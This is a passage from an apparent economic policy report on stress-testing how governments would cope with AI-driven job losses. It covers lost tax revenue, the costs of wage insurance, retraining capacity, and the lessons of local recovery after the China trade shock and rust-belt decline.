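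Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI could erode this revenue just as more people need support. If labour receives a share *s* of national income and the government taxes it at an average rate *τ*, the revenue as a share of national income is

*R* = *τs*.

If labour's share of national income (*s*) is 60% and the tax rate on it (*τ*) is 30%, labour taxes raise 18% of national income. If labour's share falls to 50%, they raise only 15%, and the tax rate would have to rise to 36% to raise 18% again. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most any labour tax could raise, relative to output, approaches zero as labour's share does.

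Employee pay and benefits in the United States make up about half of gross domestic income, a smaller share than around 1970. The share had been falling gradually for decades before generative AI, so the decline does not show how much AI has contributed.

Total pay can stay almost the same even when labour's share of GDP falls. If the share falls from 50% to 45% while the economy grows by 10%, total pay falls by only 1%. The budget is in more danger if pay falls without much growth, or if spending commitments rise along with GDP.

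ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. It thinks this is highly unlikely because displaced workers will probably find other jobs.

Suppose an insurer pays its clerks 3 million euros a year, and the government collects 40% of that, or 1.2 million. The insurer then replaces the clerks with software from a foreign company that costs 1 million a year. Its profit rises by 2 million, and the government collects 20% of that, or 400,000. Unless the clerks find other jobs, tax revenue falls by 800,000 euros a year, and some of them claim benefits.

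If all the clerks find new jobs at 70% of their old pay, they will pay 840,000 euros in tax at the same rate, and total revenue will be slightly higher than before. Revenue breaks even at two-thirds of their old pay. ITIF's argument therefore holds if most people return to reasonably paid jobs, but the budget could be weaker for years while they look for work. In Levy Yeyati's model of rapid adoption, 26% of displaced workers never return.

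The example also shows why fast-growing AI profits may not help the country that lost the jobs. The software company pays tax on its profits mostly where it does business and books its income, which could be abroad. If its share price rises, most countries tax the gain only when shareholders who live there sell. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is better placed than a country that mainly buys their services, though its states and cities could still lose revenue.

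Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes to replace lost revenue from labour taxes. A constant tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it reaches people who live off capital without discouraging them from saving. They would allow taxes on AI services sold to consumers, but think taxing computing equipment too early would discourage useful investment. They also recommend preparing now, for instance through public funds that own shares in AI companies.

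These ideas suggest also measuring how easily a government could raise more revenue by taxing consumption. Countries with a value-added tax can change its rate. The United States has no national value-added tax, and its sales taxes are levied by states and localities. A consumption tax would also raise prices for a clerk living on benefits, so the government would have to return some of the money to her. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, it does this by paying everyone the same amount.

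### A fiscal stress test

A simple stress test starts by assuming that displacement reduces market income by, say, 3% of GDP. In the United States, where pay is about half of national income, that is about 6% of all pay, or roughly the wages of 10 million average workers. This loss is between those in the middle and high scenarios for 2030 described earlier.

If the loss is 3% of GDP a year and the income stabilisation coefficient is 44%, the EU average, the treasury bears about 1.3% of GDP a year (3% × 0.44) before it starts any new programme. About 0.9% is lost revenue and 0.4% is extra benefits. As a rough check, Romer and Romer assume that a 1% fall in GDP worsens the budget balance by 0.4% of GDP, which would give 1.2% for the same loss.

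The table repeats the calculation for other coefficients. The last row adds emergency measures that cover another 37% of the loss, as they did in the EU in 2020. The debt figures assume that the same loss continues for five years, that the government borrows the whole cost at 4% interest, and that GDP does not change.

| Case | Cost to the treasury each year | Loss left to households each year | Added debt after five years |
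|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria (17%) | 0.5% of GDP | 2.5% of GDP | 2.8% of GDP |
| United States, older estimate (34%) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| EU average (44%) | 1.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Belgium (61%) | 1.8% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| EU average plus emergency measures (81%) | 2.4% | 0.6% | 13.2% |

Bulgaria's budget seems least strained, but only because Bulgarian households bear most of the loss. A test that measures only public debt will therefore score governments higher for insuring people badly, so the result has to include the third column.

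At 4% interest, even the largest increase in debt, 13% of GDP, would add about 0.5% of GDP a year in interest payments, which many governments could manage. The danger is greater if lenders respond by charging a higher rate on all of the government's debt. For a country with debt of 95% of GDP, one extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost almost 1% of GDP a year, nearly as much as the automatic support. For a country with debt of 25% of GDP, it would cost only 0.25% of GDP a year.

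An AI version should also track where the lost wages go. Suppose half become domestic profits taxed at 20%, and the rest go abroad or to untaxed gains. The government would then recover 0.3% of GDP, reducing the automatic cost from 1.3% to 1.0%. A harsher version would combine displacement with a recession, in which profits also fall.

### What a new programme would add

The test can then include a specific policy, such as insuring American workers against disruption from AI, which Litan argues for in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The cost of such a scheme depends mainly on how many people claim, how much each receives and for how long.

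A simple form of wage insurance would pay displaced workers half the difference between their old and new wages for two years. Suppose five million Americans who earned $60,000 lose their jobs and all find new ones at 70% of that pay. Each would lose $18,000 a year in wages and receive $9,000 from the scheme. If all of them claimed at the same time, the scheme would cost $45 billion a year, or about 0.15% of GDP, and $90 billion over the two years.

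That is small next to American spending in the pandemic, which Romer puts at $5.2 trillion, including $748 billion for expanded unemployment benefits and $870 billion for one-off payments to households. She judged the unemployment benefits highly appropriate but not the one-off payments, because much of that money went to people who had not lost income.

Wage insurance is cheap partly because it pays only people who have found work. If only half of the five million found jobs, it would cost $22.5 billion a year, but the saving would arise because the other 2.5 million were still out of work. They would need unemployment benefits and then perhaps social assistance, and they would pay little tax. A government should therefore budget for wage insurance and long-term unemployment together, using the same forecast of how many people find new jobs.

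## Measuring retraining and job-placement capacity

The cost of supporting displaced workers depends heavily on how many of them find new jobs. Governments try to raise that number with active labour market policies, such as training, job-search help and hiring subsidies. To judge how well these programmes would handle rapid job loss, an analyst needs to know how much the government spends on them, how many people they can serve at once, and how much they help each person. Comparisons between countries often use spending alone.

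A government that spends 100 million euros a year on courses costing 5,000 euros each can train 20,000 people. If a course raises the chance of having a job two years later by five percentage points, the programme puts an extra 1,000 people in work, at a cost of 100,000 euros per extra person employed. If the trainees were among 200,000 people who lost their jobs that year, the programme raises the whole group's employment rate by half a percentage point. Doubling the budget would double the result only if colleges could find the teachers and employers wanted another 20,000 trainees.

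### Spending and earnings losses in seven countries

Some of the evidence for spending more comes from the study of mass layoffs by Bertheau and colleagues, which found much larger earnings losses in southern Europe than in Scandinavia. The results for individual countries don't follow a simple north-south divide. French workers did about as well as Danish ones, while Austrians lost as much as Italians in the first year but later recovered more.

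| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Fall in the chance of having a job after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points |

In the three southern countries, people who never returned to work accounted for about 75% to 80% of the fall in employment.

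In an earlier working-paper version of the study, *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022) found that differences in the workers and their employers explained at most about a third of the gap between Denmark and any southern country. They then estimated the earnings loss three years after displacement for each country and layoff year, and compared the resulting 132 estimates with each country's labour market institutions at the time.

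Spending on active labour market policies was a key predictor of earnings losses. When these policies' share of all labour market spending was ten percentage points higher, earnings losses were about five points smaller. The pattern also held within individual countries over time, and training accounted for most of it. Union coverage and employment protection explained little of the variation in losses.

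The 132 estimates come from only seven countries, so this evidence is weaker than it may look. The active share of labour market spending is also an awkward measure, because the total includes unemployment benefits. In a slump, benefit payments rise and the active share falls. Displaced workers also do worse in a slump, so their outcomes and the active share would move together even if the programmes achieved nothing. Slumps probably don't explain the whole result, because the researchers adjusted for the unemployment rate and found a similar pattern when they measured spending against GDP, but they still described the result as "only descriptive".

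Bertheau and colleagues left this finding out when they published the study in a journal in 2023. The article keeps the comparison between countries and the finding that many displaced workers move to worse-paying firms, but for the role of institutions it only refers readers to the working paper. The article gives no reason for the omission, which does not necessarily mean that the result was withdrawn. However, the published article can't be cited as evidence that active labour market policies reduce earnings losses.

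### How much programmes help participants

Evaluations of individual programmes are a better guide to the effect per person. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies, most of them European. The table gives the typical effects in the studies that measured employment.

| Time since the programme ended | Rise in participants' employment rate |
|---|---|
| Less than one year | 1–3 percentage points |
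| One to two years | 3–5 points |
| More than two years | 5–12 points |

Job-search help had similar effects in the short and long run. Training and subsidised jobs with private employers took longer to show benefits, so an official who judged a training programme after six months would probably conclude that it had failed. Subsidised public-sector jobs had little effect and sometimes reduced later employment. Women and the long-term unemployed gained more than average, and older workers gained less.

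Only 16% of the estimates measure effects beyond two years. Researchers may have followed the more promising programmes for longer, which would exaggerate the improvement over time. Few of the studies report costs, so the effects alone cannot establish which programmes are worth the money.

The effects also might not hold if programs were greatly expanded. If a course helps one bookkeeper get a job that another would otherwise have taken, an evaluation counts a success even though total employment is unchanged. Card and colleagues cite a French experiment by Crépon and others as a rare attempt to measure this displacement. The experiment varied the share of young jobseekers in each area who received placement help. Some of the participants' gains came at the expense of jobseekers who had received no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The effect per person could therefore be much smaller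 than in the table if a whole occupation is shrinking.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Retraining in the United States has a poor record. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reviews earlier randomised trials that found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and a ten-year evaluation that found federal retraining did not improve outcomes. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* also finds little evidence that public retraining there has been effective.

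The closest American precedent for a programme to help workers displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which served workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid for up to three years of training and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they studied. The government stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that the participants were still earning less four years later. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2013), Muhlhausen, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited the evaluation as further proof that the programme was ineffective and costly.

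Hyman (2022), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated that workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US retraining programme for people laid off because of trade, earned $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers outside it. Government investigators decided whether trade had caused each group's layoffs, and some approved more cases than others. Groups were assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could use records for 300,000 workers to compare similar people with different chances of approval. In the hardest-hit regions, participants were also more likely to change industries and move to places with better opportunities. By the end of the ten years, however, they no longer earned more per year than the others.

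Timing probably explains much of the conflict. A worker who studies for two years earns little during that time, so a four-year evaluation covers all of the lost earnings but only part of any later gain. Participants were also compared with ordinary benefit claimants, whose industries may have been in less trouble, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Hyman's method largely avoids this problem, but it measures the effect only for borderline cases that a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. The programme seems to have sped up recovery for at least some workers without permanently raising their pay.

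### Wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered wage insurance to older workers. Jacobs and Canedy cite a 2024 study by Hyman and others, who compared workers above and below the minimum age of 50. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they went back to work sooner.

Wage insurance encourages people to start work because it pays only once they do, while training requires them to give up months of possible earnings. A government could also expand wage insurance much faster than a college system, because the insurance needs no classrooms and an agency can check most claims against wage records.

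The evidence on wage insurance comes from people around the age of 50 who competed for jobs with others, most of whom had no such subsidy. If millions of workers had it, some would beat others to the same vacancies. It may also encourage a clerk to take a job that AI will soon eliminate.

### Labour programmes and suicide

Programmes that keep people in contact with work might also protect their health. Stuckler, Basu and colleagues (2009), in *The public health effect of economic crises and alternative policy responses in Europe*, studied 26 EU countries from 1970 to 2007. For each percentage-point rise in unemployment, suicides among people under 65 rose by 0.79%. Overall death rates did not consistently rise, partly because fewer people died on the roads.

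The link between unemployment and suicide was weaker where governments spent more on active labour market policies. Each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with a 0.79% rise in suicides, and each extra $10 of spending per head reduced that figure by 0.038 percentage points. If every extra $10 made the same difference, the link would disappear at about $210 per head.

That figure is very uncertain. The range for the reduction is 0.004 to 0.071 points, which would put the necessary spending between about $110 and $2,000 per head. The study also used national totals, so it cannot show whether the people who died had lost their jobs or whether the benefit went to programme participants. Countries with large labour programmes often also have generous benefits and good access to health care, either of which could explain the pattern. The finding justifies tracking suicide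 rates during a wave of displacement, but a finance ministry could not use it to set a budget.

### Comparing capacity with the monthly inflow

Training capacity is easiest to compare with job losses when it is expressed as a monthly flow. If a country has *P* training places and the average course lasts *d* months, then *P*/*d* people can start each month. If *W* caseworkers can each handle *L* clients at a time, and clients need help for an average of *m* months, they can take on *WL*/*m* new clients a month.

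The main US programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. About 500,000 people a year join its streams for low-income adults and dislocated workers, according to Jacobs and Canedy. Around 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. That is about 16,700 new trainees a month, so if courses last six months on average, about 100,000 people are in training at any time.

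The next table compares this with four possible waves of displacement: the middle and high scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, the Goldman Sachs forecast, and a case in which all 6.1 million workers with high AI exposure and low adaptive capacity lose their jobs within three years. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, report that 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women. The calculation assumes that one in four displaced workers needs a course.

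| Wave of displacement | Jobs lost per month | New trainees per month | Compared with current intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle scenario, 4 million over 3.5 years | 95,000 | 24,000 | 1.4 times |
| Goldman Sachs, 15 million over 10 years | 125,000 | 31,000 | 1.9 times |
| Low-capacity workers, 6.1 million over 3 years | 169,000 | 42,000 | 2.5 times |
| High scenario, 22 million over 3.5 years | 524,000 | 131,000 | 7.9 times |

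These trainees would be in addition to the people who already use the programme. In recent years, only about 23% of trainees came through the stream for dislocated workers, which would be about 3,800 a month at the current intake. The two scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give net losses in cognitive jobs, so the number of people displaced could be higher. It could also be lower if employers cut jobs mainly by not replacing people who leave.

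At $2,500 each, the extra vouchers would cost about $0.7 billion a year in the middle scenario and $3.9 billion in the high one. Money would not be the main obstacle, but colleges would have to find teachers, and a $2,500 voucher would not cover the cost of a nursing degree.

The same figures cast doubt on the more optimistic results of Levy Yeyati's retraining model. Its standard case assumes that the system can move 2.6% of the workforce into new jobs each year, which in the United States would be about 4.4 million people. The federal programme helps 500,000 and trains 200,000. Many other people retrain at work or at community colleges, and the government spends about $25 billion a year on Pell Grants for low-income students, so true capacity is well above 200,000, but nobody knows whether it is close to 4.4 million.

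Caseworkers are easier to add. If displaced workers take 6.3 months to find a job, as in the flow model's slower-hiring case, about 600,000 of them would need help at any time in the middle scenario. At an assumed 100 clients per caseworker, that would require 6,000 more caseworkers, or two or three at each of the country's roughly 2,300 public job centres. The high scenario would require about 33,000, or 14 at each centre. An analyst should also find out how quickly the agencies hired in 2009 and 2020.

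### Retraining when AI changes the destination jobs

AI-exposed workers seem to gain more from retraining for jobs that are less exposed to AI than for jobs that are more exposed. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person from an equally exposed occupation who had received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for highly exposed jobs gained only about $1,040 per quarter.

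In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimated that the gain for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. For example, former customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers.

These results may overstate how much retraining would help in an AI shock. People who sign up for a course may be more motivated than those who don't, and matching cannot fully account for this. The 2025 version follows earnings for only three quarters after training. The largest gains also came when employers were unusually short of staff, and Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more when firms are considering applicants they would normally reject.

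Card and colleagues instead found larger effects in recessions. This may be because employers can be choosier in a recession, so training helps an applicant stand out. Most of their evidence is from Europe, where the programmes and participants differ, and there is no good basis for choosing between the two results. A stress test should therefore not assume that the gains of 2022–24 would continue in an AI-driven recession.

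Jacobs and Canedy examined 23 million records from the same federal system and reached more pessimistic conclusions. Only about 5% of participants received any training. Among those with usable records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. About 76% of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work. Before training, trainees earned about half as much as other participants, often after a temporary drop in pay, so some would have seen their pay recover without a course.

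The index also leaves out people who never found a job, so even these results probably overstate the programme's success. It measures how routine a job is rather than how exposed it is to AI, and a worker can move to a less routine job that AI affects more, so the study is better evidence of how well retraining worked during earlier automation than of how well it would work with AI. The trainees were young, with a median age of 30, and 62.5% had low incomes, so neither a 50-year-old payroll clerk nor a software developer would be a typical participant.

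If AI later eliminates the new job too, the worker has less time to recover the cost of training. Suppose a course raises her pay by *G* a year and there is a chance *h* each year that the new job disappears. Her expected gain over *n* years is

*G*(1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ)/*h*.

The $1,470 quarterly gain makes *G* about $5,900. Over ten years, the expected gain is about $47,000 if *h* is 5% and $26,000 if *h* is 20%. A worker who could have earned $40,000 a year but spends nine months in training gives up $30,000, so the course pays off only in the safer occupation. If she could not have found work, she gives up much less, and even training for the riskier occupation may be worthwhile.

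Employer-led training may reduce this risk, because an employer that takes on an apprentice usually has a job in mind. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprentices had the best outcomes, but part of that advantage may arise because employers choose whom to accept. Apprenticeships made up only 2% of the federal programme's training in 2023–24.

A count of training places should record which jobs the courses lead to. Truck driving was the most common destination for recent trainees, at about 16%, followed by registered nursing at 5%. If self-driving trucks removed most openings for new drivers, only about 14,000 of the 16,700 monthly places would remain useful, unless colleges could move the teachers and money to other courses.

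## Measuring whether local economies can replace lost jobs

A retrained clerk still needs someone to hire her, and most people look for work close to home. After the China trade shock, many American factory towns never replaced the jobs they lost, but some places with similar losses did. The differences between them suggest what to measure before the next shock, and show why job growth does not mean that displaced workers have recovered.

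### How exposed each area was

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of US counties where most people both live and work. For each manufacturing industry, they calculated how much imports from China had grown relative to the size of the US market. They then weighted each industry by its share of local jobs in 2000 and added up the results:

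exposure = Σ *sⱼ* × Δ*mⱼ*,

where *sⱼ* is industry *j*'s share of the area's jobs and Δ*mⱼ* is the growth in its imports as a percentage of the US market.

Suppose a quarter of a town's jobs are in furniture factories, and furniture imports from China grow by an amount equal to 16% of the US furniture market. If no other local industry competes with China, the town's exposure is 4 percentage points (0.25 × 16). The actual exposure of North Hickory, a furniture-making area in North Carolina, was 4.4 points. Exposure was usually much lower, at about 0.5 points a decade for an area at the 25th percentile and 1.2 at the 75th.

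Imports can also rise because American demand changes. To isolate the effect of China's own growth, the researchers predicted each area's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

Their method compares areas with each other, so it cannot show how many jobs the whole country lost. If AI removed 5% of the jobs in every city, it would show no effect.

### Damage that outlasted the shock

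China's share of US manufacturing imports was 23.4% in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, so the competition had stopped intensifying. Yet the exposed areas had not recovered by 2019. For each point of exposure, they had lost 1.8 more manufacturing jobs per 100 working-age residents than other areas, and 1.7 more jobs overall. Other local employers had made up almost none of the loss, or about a quarter of it according to household surveys.

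Income per head grew 1.8% less in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government transfers per head grew about 2.7% more, but transfers are much smaller than total income, so the increase offset little of the shortfall.

Most of the extra money came through Social Security, which pays retirement and disability pensions, and Medicare, public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly rose. In effect, the American system cushioned the shock by supporting people who had stopped working for good.

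Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, linked greater exposure to Chinese competition with more deaths from causes such as drug and alcohol abuse. Total mortality can fall in a downturn, as it did in the areas the Great Recession hit hardest, so officials need to track these causes of death separately.

### Why so few people left

Autor and colleagues found only modest net out-migration, mainly among immigrants and people aged 25 to 39, although many economists had expected displaced workers to move to places with more jobs. By 2019, the number of residents aged 25 to 39 had grown about 4% less in areas at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th. Exposure had no clear effect on the number aged 40 to 64.

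People were also slow to leave coal-mining areas. US coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, but the job losses had no clear effect on the population of mining areas for about 25 years.

People may stay in a struggling area for several reasons. Homeowners may not be able to sell for enough to buy elsewhere, and renters benefit from falling rents. Many people depend on nearby relatives for childcare or financial help. Other places where they would look for work may also be losing jobs.

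### When a place recovers but its workers do not

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), found that the exposed areas eventually regained jobs. It used earnings records from 43 states to follow individual workers as well as areas. The table compares an area whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average area. The job figures are per 10,000 working-age residents in 2000.

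| Difference in the change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −80 | −140 |
| Other jobs | +50 | +350 |
| All jobs | −30 | +210 |
| Share of working-age residents with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

By 2019, the exposed area had gained more jobs than the average area, but a smaller share of its residents had jobs because its working-age population had grown even faster.

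Workers moving from manufacturing into other local jobs accounted for only about 6% of the job growth outside manufacturing. Most of the growth came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. About 62% of the net increase was in jobs that would have paid in the bottom third of the earnings distribution in 2000, and only 6% was in jobs that would have paid in the top third.

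The workforce as a whole still grew older, because existing workers became less likely to take jobs elsewhere and fewer young white workers entered.

The employment rate of people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 fell by about one percentage point by 2010, but had mostly recovered by 2019. Even so, fewer of them had moved up into well-paid work, and more had ended up in industries that pay less for similar workers. Part of the recovery in their employment rate comes from the study's method, which drops people once they turn 65. The 2019 figures therefore include nobody who was over 45 in 2000, and they leave out older workers who lost their jobs and never worked again.

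A town can therefore regain the number of jobs it lost while its displaced workers remain worse off. If a factory dismisses a 45-year-old in 2003 and a hospital hires a 25-year-old in 2016, the number of jobs is the same as before, but the first worker is no better off. To find out what happened to her, officials need to link her earnings records over time and keep tracking her if she moves away or stops working.

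In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why the jobs returned. As residents aged, they may have brought in Social Security and Medicare money that paid for local health care, which attracted younger workers and their families. If this is right, the recovery depended partly on taxes from the rest of the country.

### Germany's export gains

Germany's imports from China also surged, but its exports to China grew too, especially machine tools and cars. According to Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum, cited in the 2021 study by Autor and colleagues, job growth in German exporting regions offset the losses in regions that competed with imports. Their research also covered Germany's growing trade with eastern Europe, so trade with China explains only part of this result. In the United States, manufacturing imports from China grew by $292 billion between 2000 and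 2012, while exports to China grew by only $71 billion.

The offset helped Germany as a whole more than it helped the people who lost work. Germans in import-competing industries still had slower earnings growth than similar workers elsewhere, according to research cited in the 2025 study. A textile worker cannot easily take a job that opens at a car factory 300 kilometres away.

A test for AI should likewise estimate both local gains and local losses. A region that makes chips or electrical equipment might gain from the same technology that removes clerical jobs in a neighboring region. The two figures should stay separate, because a combined figure would hide the loss of clerical jobs.

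### Which industrial cities recovered

In *The World's Rust Belts*, Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli (2023) studied 1,993 cities in France, Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. They called a city a manufacturing hub if its share of manufacturing jobs was in the top third for its country when national manufacturing employment peaked. They counted a hub as recovered if its total employment grew at least as fast as the national average from that peak to 2010.

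By this definition, 34% of the hubs recovered. The share was 47% in Germany, 17% in the United States, and close to a third in the other countries. If an industrial past made no difference, we would expect roughly half of the hubs to beat the average, so German hubs did almost as well as other German cities.

The comparison makes Germany look better than it should. Manufacturing employment peaked there in 1990, so the study covers only 20 years of decline, compared with 40 in the United States, and the gaps between cities tended to widen over time. The study also leaves out eastern Germany, where the losses were worst. But the length of the decline doesn't explain all the differences between countries, because British hubs also had 40 years of decline and did better than American ones.

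Manufacturing hubs in the same country often had very different outcomes. In 1970, manufacturing provided 35% of jobs in Columbus, Ohio, and 39% in nearby Toledo. Over the next four decades, employment grew about one percentage point per decade faster than the national average in Columbus and 13 points per decade slower in Toledo. Education may be part of the reason, since Columbus is home to Ohio State University. In Britain, employment grew much faster in Slough than in Middlesbrough, although both started with 44% of jobs in manufacturing. But Slough is also close to London and Heathrow airport, so education does not explain every difference.

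Among cities with the same share of manufacturing, each extra percentage point of graduates at the peak was associated with employment growth 2.95 points faster per decade. NBER's *Global Evidence on the Decline and Recovery of Rust Belt Cities* (2024) reports that the graduate share was 1.7 points lower in American hubs than in other American cities, a wider gap than in the other countries. Multiplying the two figures gives American hubs a disadvantage of about five points of employment growth per decade.

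The 2.95 figure does not apply directly to a modern city, because graduates made up only 4.3% of workers in the average city at the peak, so one extra point was a large difference. Where 35% of workers have degrees, one extra point would probably matter much less. It is safer to compare a city with others in the same country, using standard deviations. In the study, a one-standard-deviation higher graduate share, about three points, was associated with 9.1 points more growth per decade.

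The China trade shock followed a similar pattern. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of areas, but 34% of working-age people in Raleigh-Cary had degrees, compared with 16% in North Hickory. Across the country, areas with few graduates lost jobs outside manufacturing as well as in it. In areas with many graduates, the employment rate eventually rose, but partly because people left. Each point of exposure reduced the working-age population of these areas by about 9%, and an employment rate can rise simply because jobless people move away.

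### Using old universities to isolate the effect of graduates

Graduates may move to cities that are already likely to grow, which would make them a sign of growth and not a cause. To deal with this, Gagliardi and colleagues used what economists call an instrument, in this case the driving distance from each city to the nearest university that had existed at least 20 years before the manufacturing peak. Nobody could have founded those universities in response to the later decline of factories.

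The calculation estimates how many more graduates a city has, and how much faster it grows, if it is closer to an old university. Dividing the growth figure by the graduate figure gives the effect of graduates on growth. If nearer cities had a share of graduates two percentage points higher and grew six points faster per decade, each extra point in the share of graduates would raise growth by three points per decade.

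This works only if old universities affect later growth solely through the number of graduates. They probably affect it in other ways. A university employs thousands of people, and its students rent flats and eat in local cafés. Its research can produce new companies, and it may run the regional hospital. Founders may also have chosen cities that were already centres of government or trade. The calculation would include all of this in the estimated effect of graduates, which may therefore be too large.

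The researchers checked for one warning sign, faster growth in cities near old universities before manufacturing peaked, and did not find it. They also cite a study by Howard, Weinstein and Yang, which compared US counties that had received a teacher-training college with counties that had received an asylum. The colleges, many of which later became universities, helped offset manufacturing decline. This is good evidence that a university helps, but it cannot separate the effect of the graduates from that of the institution.

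Even if graduates help a city, they may do so partly by attracting employers that would otherwise have gone to another city. This could be one reason educational attainment did not predict how EU countries coped with the 2008 crisis. Cities could not all grow faster than the national average, even if every city trained more graduates.

### Indicators for a local test

| Indicator | What to measure | Evidence | How it can mislead |
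|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate share | Share of workers with degrees, compared with other cities in the country | Strongest of the five, from two kinds of factory decline | AI may reduce demand for graduates |
| Industrial diversity | How evenly jobs are spread across industries | Some, from the China trade shock | Different industries may employ the same occupations |
| Housing cost | Rents and prices locally and in places with vacancies | Plausible explanation for low migration | Cheap housing helps a household cope but discourages moving |
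| Migration | Arrivals and departures, separately and by age | Few people left after the trade shock | A shrinking population may mean fewer arrivals |
| Nearby vacancies | Suitable vacancies per jobseeker within commuting distance | Not tested in these studies | The same shock may remove the vacancies |

Autor and colleagues measured industrial specialisation by squaring each industry's share of local jobs and adding the results. If one industry provides half of a town's jobs and ten others provide 5% each, the index is 0.275 (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²). For a city with 20 equally sized industries, it is 0.05. The trade shock seemed to do more damage in specialised areas, but most of the differences could have been due to chance.

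For AI, calculating the same index for occupations would make more sense. A city with insurers, hospitals, law firms and government offices has a varied economy, but all of them employ people to process forms. The exposure formula could also use occupations if the growth in imports were replaced with a forecast of how far AI will reduce demand for each occupation, though such forecasts are much less certain than trade records.

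Higher housing costs can cancel out the benefit of a better job in another city. A clerk who would earn 300 euros a month more after tax but pay 500 more in rent would be 200 euros a month worse off if she moved. Falling house prices in the area that lost jobs can also delay its recovery, because people often borrow against their houses to start businesses.

Migration figures need particular care because the 2021 and 2025 studies reached different results. The 2021 study found a small net outflow, while the 2025 study found that workers in exposed areas became less likely to take jobs elsewhere and that fewer workers arrived from other areas. The studies used different data and adjusted differently for past population growth. Neither supports a plan that relies on most displaced workers moving away.

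Vacancies are the most direct measure of whether a clerk could find work, but an analyst needs to compare them with the number of people competing for them. Suppose a town has 300 unemployed people and 150 vacancies they could fill, or two people for each vacancy. If an insurer then dismisses 450 clerks with similar skills, there will be five people for each vacancy. The analyst should also leave out vacancies that displaced workers are not qualified for, and record what the others pay. Remote jobs could widen the search beyond commuting distance, though many of them involve computer work that AI could also do.

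### Would graduates still protect a place from AI?

Graduates helped industrial cities recover because the jobs that were growing in number required graduates. Gagliardi and colleagues found that cities with more graduates gained more jobs in services such as research, education and finance. They found little sign that a higher graduate share slowed the loss of factory jobs. AI affects many of the tasks in these service jobs.

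The history also suggests that the advantage of cities with many graduates is not permanent. In the two decades before manufacturing peaked, these cities grew no faster than cities with few graduates. Their advantage appeared when employers began to need different workers, and it could disappear if those needs changed again.

The loss of well-paid office workers would also hurt the businesses that serve them. Moretti estimated in earlier research that each manufacturing job lost in an American city eventually led to the loss of another 1.6 jobs in local services such as shops, restaurants and construction. The number may be different for lawyers or software developers, but they also spend money on restaurants and home renovations.

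A high graduate share can also hide vulnerable people, such as clerical staff at universities and government offices in the college towns and state capitals that Manning and Aguirre identified.

But graduates can often adjust more easily. In the 2025 study, college-educated workers became more likely to leave exposed areas for jobs elsewhere, while other workers became less likely to. Graduates also tend to have more savings. A city's universities and hospitals would remain after local firms cut staff. Pittsburgh lost its steel industry but later attracted jobs in health care, robotics and software, partly because of its universities. New companies that use AI may also want to be near people with technical skills.

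These advantages would help most if other cities or industries were hiring graduates. Pittsburgh recovered while demand for graduates was growing nationally, and moving away from an exposed area helps less if the same jobs are disappearing everywhere. The graduate share is therefore a weaker indicator for AI job losses than it was for factory closures, though there is no direct evidence yet of how much weaker.

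An analyst could split the graduate share into those who must be physically present to do their work, such as nurses and surgeons, and those who work mainly on computers. The analyst could then run the local test twice, counting the computer-based graduates first as protection and then as workers at risk. If a city copes only in the first version, its government should also prepare for the second.

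## Measuring whether help arrives in time

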